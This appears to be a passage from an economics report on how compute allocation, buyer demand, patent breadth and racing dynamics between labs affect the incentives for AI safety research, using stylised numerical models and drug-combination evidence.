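The regulator tries to minimize this risk without reducing customers' services over the period by more than 11.5% of what they would have received, or delaying any stage of capability by more than a year. If all the extra compute comes from customers, the safety share can rise to almost 15%, which reduces the risk from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early reduces it to 51%, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. In the 25% case, the same approach reduces the risk to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the 51% by less than one percentage point.

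Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on how much of it customers can use once capability research is finished. If they can use most of it, delaying that research hurts them more than losing compute during the 18 months. Gan puts the threshold at customers ending up with 63.5% of all compute. Below that, capability research should give up some compute too. It should also contribute if the regulator wants much more safety research than this budget allows, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last.

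Whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or from customers depends on how compute is initially divided. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, it is the better source, no matter how much compute customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

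Gan also considers a regulator who has to fix the compute shares before knowing whether safety research spills over into capability. In the cases with spillovers, a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capability compute. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5% by taking compute from customers initially speeds up capability research by about 2%. Taking the compute from capability research instead initially slows that research by about 8%, compared with 10% without spillovers.

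In the model, the spillover directly raises the risk only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.7% with that 14.5% safety share. The larger loss is a missed chance to reduce risk. Capability arrives sooner, so customers lose less than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who had known this could have moved more compute into safety and reduced the risk by another 5.4 points. In the worst case this loss is 5.9 points. Without spillovers, a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is loses at most 0.15 points. However, the value of 0.2 is an assumption and could easily be too low for work such as human-feedback training.

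The lab in Gan's model has no profit motive and no patents, so the model can't predict how a company would respond to a change in patent law. But it does suggest that a lab's total research might not be fixed. If safety inventions became more profitable, a lab might move compute from serving customers to safety research without cutting capability research.

### Do customers pay for safety?

The most relevant evidence on w, the weight that buyers put on safety, concerns privacy. Participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the label's purely financial value, and people who chose to use the personalized AI bid more than that. This suggests that companies could earn back money spent on data security. But a data leak hurts the person buying the label, whereas the victims of a serious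 AI accident might mostly be other people. Few real safety labels could promise complete protection, as the label in the study did.

Trust also seems to matter for whether people buy AI. In a survey with about 2,400 usable responses on payment, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people with greater trust in AI were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent (odds ratios of 1.45 for a one-time payment and 1.52 for a monthly one). Among those willing to pay, trust did not predict the amount. People may trust AI for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as good experiences with a chatbot, so this is weak evidence that making AI safer would increase sales.

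It also matters how much performance buyers have to give up to get a safer product, which is often called the alignment tax. If a safer model is just as capable and no more expensive, buyers don't have to choose between safety and capability, so we can't infer from their purchases how they would trade one for the other. Claude 4 Sonnet's results on *PropensityBench* hint that the tax can be small, but comparing different companies' models can't separate the effect of safety training from the models' other differences.

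Ren and colleagues did find one drawback of the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models, meaning that their confidence was a less reliable guide to their accuracy. This training is meant to make models more helpful as well as safer, and good calibration is arguably part of safety, so the 11.5% doesn't cleanly measure how much capability is lost by making a model safer. A better measure would compare the same model before and after safety training alone, on tasks that customers pay for.

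### How to estimate the elasticity

Nobody appears to have estimated the elasticity ε between AI safety and capability. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) includes an elasticity in a theoretical model, but it is between two goods produced with AI.

An estimate would need to show how buyers' willingness to trade capability for safety changes as safety becomes scarcer. In the formula, this trade-off is w(S/C)^(−1/ε). Suppose buyers would give up 2 units of capability for one more unit of safety when S/C is 0.1, and researchers then ask how many units they would give up when S/C is 0.05.

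| Capability that buyers would now give up | Implied ε |
|---|---|
| 2.5 units | about 3 |
| 4 units | 1 |
| 8 units | 0.5 |

A study that measured the trade-off at only one level of safety could not distinguish a low ε from a high w. So even much stronger evidence that people will pay for safety would not settle whether safety and capability are complements.

Researchers already have suitable methods. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) had people choose between hypothetical AI plans that differed in price and data handling. A similar experiment could vary how often a system causes accidents and how difficult a task it can finish. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) comes closer to safety, with 829 people in four countries choosing between AI systems with different ethical traits for medical, financial or educational use. People may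 exaggerate how much they care in hypothetical choices because they don't have to pay. *PRISM-X* (2026) reduced this problem by taking bids for real subscriptions. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing the service paid only that cost, so bidders gained nothing by bidding more or less than the subscription was worth to them. All three studies recruited individuals, but a full estimate would also need to include businesses like the bank.

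The choice of units is a harder problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the numbers needed to model how AI speeds up its own development, and gives a value of about 6.5 for how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. That value holds only for one way of converting benchmark scores into capability. The value of ε also depends on how capability and safety are measured, and safety has no index comparable to the one used for capability. An experiment could avoid some of this problem by using concrete quantities, such as accidents per thousand tasks, but the result would apply only to that kind of accident.

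Estimating δ would require labs' internal records of how much compute and staff time each project used and how much it changed both the safety and the capability of a fixed model. Anthropic, at least, does not seem to have such records ready. It plans its compute in total rather than by workload, and its 6% figure for safety relies on staff's best efforts to label a single week of work.

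## What does broader patent protection do to safety research?

Without an estimate of ε, the elasticity of substitution between safety and capability, nobody can say how strongly AI research would respond to a change in patent law. But we can work out whether broader patents would help or harm safety research at different values of ε.

No published model appears to examine how broader patent protection affects safety research, though several include some of the necessary elements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the theory of patent races, in which firms compete to invent something first, but it covers how fast the firms go rather than what the winner's patent covers. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing technologies whose harms are uncertain and asks how a regulator could steer between them. Other models of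 AI development use different policies, such as the price of computing power in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) and a limit on risk in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

The calculations below about AI are therefore illustrations. They borrow their logic from published theory, but the numbers are made up.

### How economists think about breadth

Early economic work on patents mostly focused on how long they should last. A government can also choose how broad to make them, so it can provide the same reward with a long, narrow patent or a short, broad one. If an invention has to earn 100 to repay its inventor, a narrow patent might bring in 5 a year for 20 years and a broad one 20 a year for 5 years (ignoring interest).

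Gilbert and Shapiro (1990), in *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, give conditions under which patents should last forever and be only broad enough to provide the required reward. Roughly, if each extra unit of profit from a higher price costs customers more than the last, giving the inventor a small profit for a long time does less harm than a large profit for a short time. Gallini (1992), in *Patent Policy and Costly Imitation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that rivals can pay to invent around a patent, achieving the same result by a method its claims don't cover. Longer patents make this more worthwhile, so extra years may not increase the inventor's reward. In her model, the best patents are broad, and short enough that nobody imitates them.

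These results partly depend on what customers do when a patent makes a product expensive. Some switch to an inferior version that the patent doesn't cover, and others go without. A broader patent leaves fewer inferior versions to switch to, but it also lets the holder charge more, so more people go without. Denicolò (1996) suggests that competition in the product market also explains some of the disagreement. Short, broad patents are more likely to be best when that competition is less efficient.

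All of this concerns a single invention, but AI companies improve on each other's methods every few months. For such industries, O'Donoghue, Scotchmer and Thisse (1998), in *Patent Breadth, Patent Life, and the Pace of Technological Progress*, define the effective patent life as the time until the patent expires or a better product that falls outside the patent replaces the patented one, whichever comes first. If a better training method arrives after 18 months and doesn't infringe, the effective life is 18 months, even though the patent has more than 18 years left.

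Leading breadth, which protects against later improvements, lengthens a patent's effective life. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare very broad patents that expire fairly soon with long, narrow ones. New products spread more widely under the broad, short patents, while research costs are lower under the long, narrow ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Patent Breadth, Patent Life and the Pace of Technological Improvement*, concludes that lagging breadth, which only protects against imitations, isn't enough when ideas for improvements come often.

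In other models, broader patents speed up innovation only up to a point, which weakens the case for very broad patents in AI. In Chor and Lai (2014), innovation is fastest at some finite breadth, and the breadth that is best for welfare is smaller still. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, also finds that too much protection slows innovation. A company that already sells the leading product has less to gain from inventing its successor, because the new product would take sales from the old one. If strong leading breadth forces a challenger to compensate the leader for those lost sales, the challenger has the same reason to hold back.

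These models are about how much inventing gets done and what it costs. Patent breadth changes the direction of research only if it affects one kind of research more than another.

### Broader patents for everyone, or only for safety

Appropriability is the share of an invention's value that its inventor can keep. Let b be the appropriability of safety inventions divided by the appropriability of capability inventions. The private return to safety research relative to capability research is then:

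R = b w(S/C)^((ε−1)/ε)

As before, w is the weight that buyers put on safety and S/C is the ratio of safety to capability. Setting w = 0.2, S/C = 0.1 and b = 1 gives the values of R calculated earlier. The last column shows the value of b at which the two kinds of research would pay equally well.

| ε | R when b = 1 | b needed for equal returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.043 | about 23 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
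| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

If a reform broadened all patents and inventors in both fields kept 20% more than before, b would stay at 1. AI research as a whole would pay better and might grow, but its direction would not change.

Broadening patents only for safety inventions would raise b, but inventors can't keep more than 100% of what buyers would pay, so if capability inventors keep 30%, b can't exceed 3.3. That is less than what is needed at ε = 3 or ε = 1. For b to reach 23, the law would also have to cut capability inventors' share to about 4%, drastically weakening their protection, including whatever they get from secrecy.

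Taken literally, the formula also implies that everyone would stay in capability research if b rose from 1 to 20 at ε = 3, because its returns would still be slightly higher. Real researchers have different skills and interests, so some would presumably move to safety research well before the returns were equal.

At ε = 0.5, safety research already pays better in this example, and b determines where the ratio of safety to capability eventually settles. Setting R equal to 1 gives:

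S/C = w × b

With b = 1, the ratio settles at 0.2. Doubling b would double the ratio to 0.4. As with a temporary subsidy, the effect would last only as long as the policy.

At ε = 3, a temporary policy could in principle be enough, because the b needed to keep researchers in safety falls as safety catches up. The required b would be 5 once S and C were equal and 1 once S/C reached about 11, but the policy would have to start at b = 23, which is implausible.

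A higher b could also compensate for the externality. In the earlier example, the private weight of 0.2 corresponded to a social weight of 0.67. At ε = 0.5, the ratio would settle at 0.67 if b were 3.3. That is the highest b can be when capability inventors keep 30%, so patents could fully compensate for the externality only if safety inventors captured everything buyers were willing to pay. No real patent comes close, because a holder can't charge each customer exactly what the invention is worth to them.

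In practice, b probably doesn't start at 1, and a general reform could change it unintentionally. Suppose capability inventors keep 30% of the value of their inventions, 25 points from secrecy and head starts and 5 from patents. Safety inventors keep 10%, half of it from patents. If broader claims double what patents contribute, the shares rise to 35% and 15%, and b rises from 0.33 to 0.43. At ε = 0.5, S/C would eventually be 29% higher than without the reform. If only 1 of the safety inventors' 10 points had come from patents, the safety inventors' share would rise only to 11%, b would fall to 0.31, and the same reform would favour capability.

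A general broadening of patent protection would help whichever field relies more on patents, and it isn't obvious which one does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. This is consistent with safety inventors capturing a small share of the benefit from their work. But the paper also describes all AI research, including capability research, as mostly intangible, and even if safety inventors' share is small, patents may not raise it much.

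Another problem with b is that it treats every inventor as starting from scratch. *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* argues that an analysis of patent breadth must also consider the stage after the first invention, when other people develop and improve it. A lot of safety research happens at that stage.

### Safety as an add-on to someone else's invention

Suppose a company has patented a planning method for AI agents, and the patent is broad enough to cover any agent that uses the method, including improved ones. A small firm wants to sell a version with a built-in monitor that stops the agent from deleting files it shouldn't. The monitor would be worth 10 to customers and cost 6 to develop, for a gain of 4.

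The firm needs a licence to sell its version. If it develops the monitor before negotiating, it has already spent the 6, so that cost doesn't affect the bargain. The two sides are dividing 10, and if they split it equally, the firm gets 5 after spending 6. The firm can foresee this loss, so it never develops the monitor, and the patent holder gets nothing either. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

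An agreement made before the firm spends anything would fix this. The two sides would then be dividing the gain of 4, because both know that the project will not happen otherwise. If they split it equally, the firm pays a licence fee of 2 and keeps 8, which leaves it with 2 after costs. The patent holder also gets 2 instead of nothing. An advance agreement makes any monitor that costs less than 10 worth developing, whereas without one the firm would develop only a monitor that cost less than 5.

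Suzanne Scotchmer and Jerry Green worked out much of the theory behind this in the first half of the 1990s. Their work also contains an argument for broad patents, that the first inventor makes later inventions possible and may need a share of their profits. Suppose the planning method cost 12 to develop and earned only 11 on its own. A fee of 2 from the monitor's developer would make the method worth inventing, and without the method there would be no monitor. In *Intellectual Property*, Gallini and Scotchmer treat the division of profits between original inventors and improvers as one of the main questions in patent design.

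The argument is less persuasive if the first invention is dangerous. In the usual analysis, it is a loss if nobody develops the planning method. For someone who thinks capability research is already moving too fast, it may not be a loss, and a patent rule that takes money from safety add-ons to pay for more capability moves money in the wrong direction.

Agreements made in advance can also fail. The firm has to describe the monitor in order to negotiate, and the patent holder may then build it without paying. The holder may also not believe the firm about its costs. Suppose the firm says the monitor will cost 6 and offers a fee of 2, but the holder thinks there is an even chance that it will really cost 2. Only a firm with a cost of 2 would go ahead without an agreement, and it would pay the holder 5 later. Refusing is therefore worth 2.5 to the holder on average, more than the fee of 2,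 so the holder turns the firm away even if it is telling the truth.

If the agent uses methods from four patent holders and each asks for 1.5, the fees add up to 6, which is more than the whole gain, even though each fee might look reasonable by itself. A holder may also have reasons to refuse at any price. For example, a monitor that records how often an agent tries to delete files would produce evidence that the agent's developer might prefer not to exist.

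Even a perfect agreement would leave the externality untouched, because the outsiders whom the monitor protects would have no part in it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a hold-up problem in the opposite direction. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safe before negotiating its fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. They bear the cost of accidents, but the provider still gains from safety because it can negotiate a higher fee for a safer model.

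The provider may spend too little on safety, since the firms keep part of the benefit. The firms generally spend more than would maximize the industry's profits, because a safer chatbot gives each one an advantage over its competitors. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but not catastrophes.

In this model, the provider's bargaining power is a given number, and nothing depends on patents. But if a broader patent strengthened the provider's position, it might encourage the provider to spend more on safety, while it would discourage an outside firm selling a monitor. Broad patents on AI models are therefore less of a problem if the companies that own the models do most of the safety work, though those companies would also have more control over which risks anyone studies.

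Medicine has a similar problem with add-ons. Many cancer treatments combine an established "backbone" drug with a newer one, often from a different company. Towse et al. (2024) argue that current pricing rules give the backbone's owner so much bargaining power that companies negotiating on their own are unlikely to agree on a way to reward the add-on. Most such agreements would require the backbone to be priced lower in combination than alone. The parallel is only partial, because this bargaining power comes from the rules on what health systems will pay as well as from patents.

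### What happens with combinations of cancer drugs

An inventor can lose out even if nobody demands a licence fee. *Combining Complements* (Dix and Lensman, 2025) studies companies that run clinical trials to test whether two or more existing drugs work better together. If the trial succeeds, doctors can prescribe the combination by ordering each drug separately, so the company that paid for the trial can't charge for the combination itself. It earns money only by selling more of its own drugs, and the owners of the other drugs also sell more without having paid for the trial.

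Dix and Lensman call this benefit to other owners a market expansion externality, and it makes companies invent too little. It works against the more familiar effect of business stealing, in which a new product takes sales from existing ones, which can make companies invent too much.

The study covered about 28,000 cancer trials from 1990 to 2022. Combination trials made up 49% of those that companies sponsored alone and 63% of those with a public sponsor, such as a university or a government agency. For trials of exactly two drugs, the study compared sponsors' choices with random picks from all the untested pairs. The detailed figures are in Lensman's thesis, which includes the study as a chapter.

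| Pair of drugs | Sponsor | How often chosen, relative to random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both patented, same owner | Companies | about 11 times |
| Both patented, different owners | Companies | 0.46 times |
| At least one generic | Companies | 1.03 times |
| Both generic | Public | 5.05 times |

The evidence suggests that companies' preference for pairing their own drugs is not mainly due to knowing those drugs better or to the drugs working better together. When companies paired a patented drug with a generic one, shared original ownership made only a modest difference. They chose these pairs 1.76 times as often as random choice would predict if the same company had originally owned both drugs, and 1.01 times as often if it had not. In laboratory tests of every pair from a set of about 100 approved drugs, pairs from the same owner slowed tumour growth about as well as pairs from different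 owners.

The study also found that after a drug's protection ended and generic versions appeared, the original owner ran 59% fewer combination trials with the drug, other companies ran 42% more, and public sponsors ran 8% more. The total rose by 11%, so protection affected who did the research much more than how much was done. If AI resembles cancer drugs in this respect, broad patents on capability methods would shift safety research on those methods toward the patent owners, and reduce the total by less than the hold-up example suggests.

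For new combinations that included patented drugs from different companies, the companies that had not sponsored the trial gained about $27 million on average in the first year, after subtracting losses to business stealing. This gain came to more than $200 million per combination over the life of the patents. These figures cover only successful combinations that a company or public sponsor thought worth testing, so they can't show how valuable the untested ones would have been.

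The owners could in theory share the cost of a trial and divide the profits, much as the monitor firm and the patent holder could agree on a fee in advance, but only about 5% of combination trials involved several companies and no public sponsor. Lensman's thesis lists the obstacles, including uncertainty about what a combination will earn, disputes over new intellectual property, fear of liability if the combination harms patients, and antitrust law. Only 1.5% of the combinations tested ended up in treatment guidelines and in use, which must make it hard to agree on a price beforehand. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study, Starc raises the possibility that licensing or mergers between drug companies could solve much of the problem.

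Dix and Lensman mention software and hardware as a similar case. A new application makes people want better computers, but its developer gets none of the money people spend on those computers. AI safety tools could easily have the same problem. Suppose banks will buy an AI agent only if they can also buy a monitor for it. The monitor would cost 15 to develop and bring in 10 in sales, and the agent's developer would earn another 30 from the banks. An outside firm would lose 5 by building the monitor, although the two companies together would gain 25. The agent's developer would gladly build the monitor, or pay someone else to, as long as it knew the monitor would work.

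A patent that only stopped other companies from copying the monitor would not help the outside firm much, because the firm would still earn 10 and spend 15. The firm would need a claim to the combination, so that nobody could sell the agent and the monitor together without its permission. It could then demand some of the 30. But if the agent's developer also had a broad patent, each company could block the other, and they would have to bargain again.

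Dix and Lensman simulated several policies, none of which involved a change in patents. One of the cheapest was to redirect public trials toward drug combinations that companies had little reason to test. In the simulation, this increased welfare by up to $367 million for colorectal cancer alone, without a larger budget.

### Inventing around toward safer methods

Broad patents could be useful for safety inventions that replace an existing method instead of adding to it. Suppose one company has patented a way of training the AI chemistry tutor from the previous section to refuse dangerous requests. Its rivals have two alternatives. They could put an instruction to refuse at the start of every conversation, which is nearly as good for students but easier to get around. Or they could use unlearning, which is safer but, in this example, makes the tutor slightly worse at ordinary chemistry.

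We can measure how far each alternative is from the patented method with a single number, and say that a rival infringes if this distance is less than the patent's breadth. The instruction is at distance 1 and unlearning is at distance 2. Refusal training is worth 10 to a rival, the instruction 9 and unlearning 8. Suppose also that the harm to outsiders is 4 with refusal training, 6 with the instruction and 1 with unlearning. If rivals can't get a licence, they choose the most valuable method that the patent doesn't cover:

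| Breadth | What rivals use | Value to a rival | Harm to outsiders | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patent | Refusal training | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Instruction to refuse | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.5 | Unlearning | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 2.5 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a narrow patent with a breadth of 0.5 is worse than none, because rivals move to a method that is riskier than the one they would have copied. Increasing the breadth to 1.5 helps, because the patent then blocks the risky method and rivals move to the safe one. Increasing it further does harm, because the patent blocks the safe method too and rivals stop selling chemistry tutors.

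The result depends on the safer method being further away. If unlearning were at distance 1 and the instruction at distance 2, rivals would use the instruction whether the breadth was 0.5 or 1.5, and no breadth would push them to unlearning. Patent examiners and courts compare the technical features of two methods, and there is no general reason for the more different method to be safer. A legislature is also unlikely to find the right breadth for chemistry tutors without getting it wrong for something else, since the same rules apply to many technologies.

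Licensing would weaken the effect. A rival would pay up to 1 for a licence at a breadth of 0.5, 2 at 1.5, and 10 at 2.5. If the patent holder charged slightly less than these amounts, every rival would license refusal training instead of switching to another method. Broader patents would then increase the holder's income without making any tutor safer. They would steer rivals toward unlearning only if the holder refused to license, perhaps because a rival with a worse product would take fewer of its customers.

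Inventing around also costs money. Suppose unlearning earns a rival 8 a year but costs 20 to develop, and the rival can use refusal training for free once the patent expires. With two years left on the patent, unlearning would earn only 16, so the rival would do better to wait. With three years left, it would earn 24, so developing it would be worthwhile. In Gallini's model, longer patents likewise lead to more inventing around. She counts this as a reason for shorter patents, because rivals spend money to do what the patented method already does. If the new method is safer, however, some of that money buys a benefit to outsiders that her model leaves out.

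Somebody else might also have patented unlearning. A general increase in breadth would strengthen that patent too, so the rival might need a licence whichever method it chose. If the owner of the unlearning patent charged more than 8, the rival would be no better off than with a breadth of 2.5. A rule that broadened only capability patents would avoid this, but it would also lower b, making safety inventions less rewarding compared with capability inventions.

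Broad patents do some good here, but they could do harm in the example of the agent and its monitor. A patent on a planning method broad enough to block risky variants would probably also cover a version of the agent with a built-in monitor. Broad patents are more likely to help when a safer method replaces the patented one, and to hurt when a second inventor adds a safety feature to it. Much current safety work, including monitoring, adds something to an existing model, so hold-up is probably the more common problem.

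## Do stronger patents slow a race to build advanced AI or speed it up?

Several labs are trying to build advanced AI first, and a lab in a hurry has less time and compute for safety. Patents could affect how much the labs hurry.

A broader patent makes a race more valuable to win, which gives every lab more reason to go fast, but it may also keep some labs out, which reduces the pressure on the rest. Labs can be kept out only once someone holds the patent, so a broad patent on an early step toward advanced AI might speed up the race for the patent and slow the race that follows.

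### Patent races

In 1979, the economist Glenn Loury modelled firms competing for a single prize. Each firm commits a sum to research at the start, a larger sum makes an early discovery more likely, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption so that firms pay for research as they go and stop once one of them has won.

In both Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's, a bigger prize makes firms spend more, and extra firms bring the invention forward. As rivals join, each firm spends less in Loury's model, where firms pay up front, but more in Lee and Wilde's, where they pay as they go. With more rivals the race will probably end sooner, so a firm that pays as it goes expects to pay for extra speed for a shorter time. AI labs pay in both ways, since they build data centres in advance but pay for researchers and electricity every month.

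A small example in the style of Lee and Wilde shows how the two effects of a patent can offset each other. The numbers are made up. Suppose there are n identical labs, and each chooses a speed h, its chance per year of reaching the goal. Going at speed h costs kh²/2 a year, the prize is V, and nobody cares about interest. If every lab picks its best speed given what the others are doing, then:

h = (V/k) × (n − 1)/(n − ½)

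The average time until somebody wins is 1/(nh). Setting V/k so that three labs take five years gives:

| | Original prize | Prize doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Two labs | 9 years | 4.5 years |

A patent that excluded one of the three labs would slow the race a lot if the prize stayed the same. If the patent also doubled the prize, the race would be slightly faster than without the patent. The two effects cancel out when the prize rises by 80%.

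With one lab left, the formula gives a speed of zero whatever the size of the prize, because a lab with no rivals and no interest to pay has no reason to hurry. Real companies do have some reason to hurry, because they have investors and want the money sooner. Still, a patent that leaves one lab is much more likely to slow development than one that leaves two.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

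Risk depends on how labs use their resources as well as on how fast they race, so a slower race isn't necessarily safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while resources put into safety make a catastrophe less likely but delay AGI.

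When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The paper also finds that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm that drops out still suffers from a catastrophe somebody else causes, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

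For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe would cost every firm 60, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. (In the paper's model this chance depends on what firms choose, but a fixed number makes the arithmetic easier.) With n equally good firms, each expects to gain 80/n from winning and lose 12 from a catastrophe. Five firms would each expect a net gain of 4. Eight firms would each expect a net loss of 2, but a firm that quit would expect to lose 12. The critical size here is between six and seven firms.

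In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical size, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above that size they increase the risk of catastrophe. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, instead of always taxing or restricting resources.

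Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues highlight consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and a cautious public project, but not patents, so applying their results to patents is an inference. A patent that forced firms out of the race would act like consolidation, which reduces risk in their model even if the remaining firms absorb the departing firms' resources.

If a patent holder outside the race charges every lab a licence fee and none of them quits, all the labs have fewer resources, so AGI arrives later. The risk also falls if many labs are competing, but it rises if there are only a few, because the fees come partly out of safety budgets.

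The effect of a larger prize is also unclear. In the numerical example, doubling the prize to 200 would raise the critical size to about 13 firms if the risk stayed at 20%. But the larger prize would presumably make firms spend more on speed. If that doubled the risk to 40%, the critical size would be only five.

### How much does being first matter?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another paper by Gan, models a similar race numerically. It uses much the same imagined takeoff as Gan's work on dividing compute, but with three labs instead of one. Each lab chooses how much of its compute goes to capability research. Safety research stays at 5%, and customers get the rest. Labs that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the prize and the value of every lab.

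In Gan's model, racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set the same share for every lab to maximize their total payoff, that share would be 0.06%, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions carried over from the single-lab model, and Gan chooses the value of a head start so that racing labs settle on 50%, so these figures aren't forecasts.

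The model works by asking how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a lab to accept it. For a racing lab, this hurdle is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (a measure of impatience), κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. For three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from the externality, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The externality arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

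In principle, a patent could change N, κ and π. The paper reports what happens when some of them change one at a time:

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
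| Three labs, head start twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The paper doesn't discuss patent policy, but its formula can show how the effects of a patent might combine. If a broad patent reduced the number of labs from three to two, the hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 5%. The patent would have to make a head start about 72% more decisive to offset that drop.

A bigger prize alone wouldn't be enough. With two labs and the original κ, the hurdle stays below 8.3% however big the prize gets, because the only downside of speed in Gan's model is a higher chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe would also destroy the prize, so a bigger prize gives a lab more to lose as well as more to win. In the Lee and Wilde example, by contrast, a big enough prize always outweighs the loss of a rival.

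In the model, making a head start worthless would reduce the risk from 75% to 12%, even with all three labs still competing. This gives only limited support for weaker patents, because the prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership in general, which also comes from customers, data and reputation, and patents are probably a small part of it. The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. It accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when the full-speed risk is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%, averaged over the order in which the model removes the two causes.

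Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to the dangerous stage, so each would take the whole danger into account and slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Patents give much less of this benefit because the holder can refuse a licence and keep its lead.

This conclusion is very different from Bostrom's worry that openness would stop a leader from pausing to work on safety. Gan's ideal case has no leader, whereas Bostrom was thinking of labs that could still overtake one another. The model also leaves out publication delays and the fact that published work reaches foreign labs.

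### Licence fees as a tax on compute

A patent on an AI chip could make compute more expensive for everyone. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* asks when dearer compute makes AI safer. Each lab in its model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive the lab is at each. The odds that a lab avoids a disaster are s to 1, so s = 9 means a 10% chance of disaster. The higher θ is, the harder it is to keep a better-performing system safe. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.

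If the labs are identical, a higher price of compute makes AI safer if and only if θ is above α/β. To see why, suppose compute gets cheaper and a lab doubles both kinds of spending. The extra safety spending multiplies s by 2^α, while the better performance divides it by 2^(θβ). Let α and β both be 0.5, so that the threshold for θ is 1, and start from a 10% chance of disaster:

- At θ = 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1, and the chance of disaster rises to 13.6%. Cheap compute is dangerous, so a licence fee on chips would help.
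- At θ = 0.5, the odds rise to about 10.7 to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to 8.5%. A licence fee would do harm.

Labs might not increase both kinds of spending by the same proportion. The paper finds the labs' best choices by computer and checks the condition for many combinations of values, so the condition is well tested but not proven. Nobody seems to know θ for real AI systems.

Most AI patents cover methods, not chips. If a patent holder withheld a performance method from every lab, the effect would be closer to reducing B than to raising the price of compute. Halving B for all the labs would leave their chances of winning unchanged. At θ = 1, it would also double s if they kept spending the same amounts. The labs would probably respond by spending somewhat less on safety, but withholding the method still looks better for safety than charging a fee that also raises the cost of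 safety research.

A patent held by one of the competing labs gives that lab an advantage. The paper models a similar case, in which one lab pays less for compute. A large enough discount brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the other labs practically can't compete and the favoured lab can concentrate on safety. But a small discount can make things worse, especially when θ is high. By analogy, a patent might help if it is broad enough to end the competition, but could do harm if it gives its owner only a modest edge.

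The result for large discounts depends on labs caring only about winning. A lab that also wanted AI sooner for its own sake might keep rushing after its rivals gave up.

Which lab gets the advantage also matters. In a version of the model where only the winner can cause a disaster, helping a lab that thinks safety is hard is better than helping one that thinks it is very easy. If the two labs' views are closer together, helping the more cautious one can backfire. A government handing out discounts could try to take this into account, but a patent office has to give the patent to whoever qualifies, even if they are careless about safety.

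### Holding patents to delay dangerous AI

Some people have suggested using patents to slow AI development. The idea is modeled on patent trolls, companies that make no products and earn money by suing those that do. An activist who held a patent would instead refuse to license it to anyone.

*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a forum post, proposes using patents to block several kinds of harmful technology. For example, it suggests inventing new polluting processes and patenting them, so that nobody can use them in countries that enforce patents but don't control pollution. It gives India as an example of such a country. The same reasoning might appeal to someone in a country with working patent courts and no law on advanced AI.

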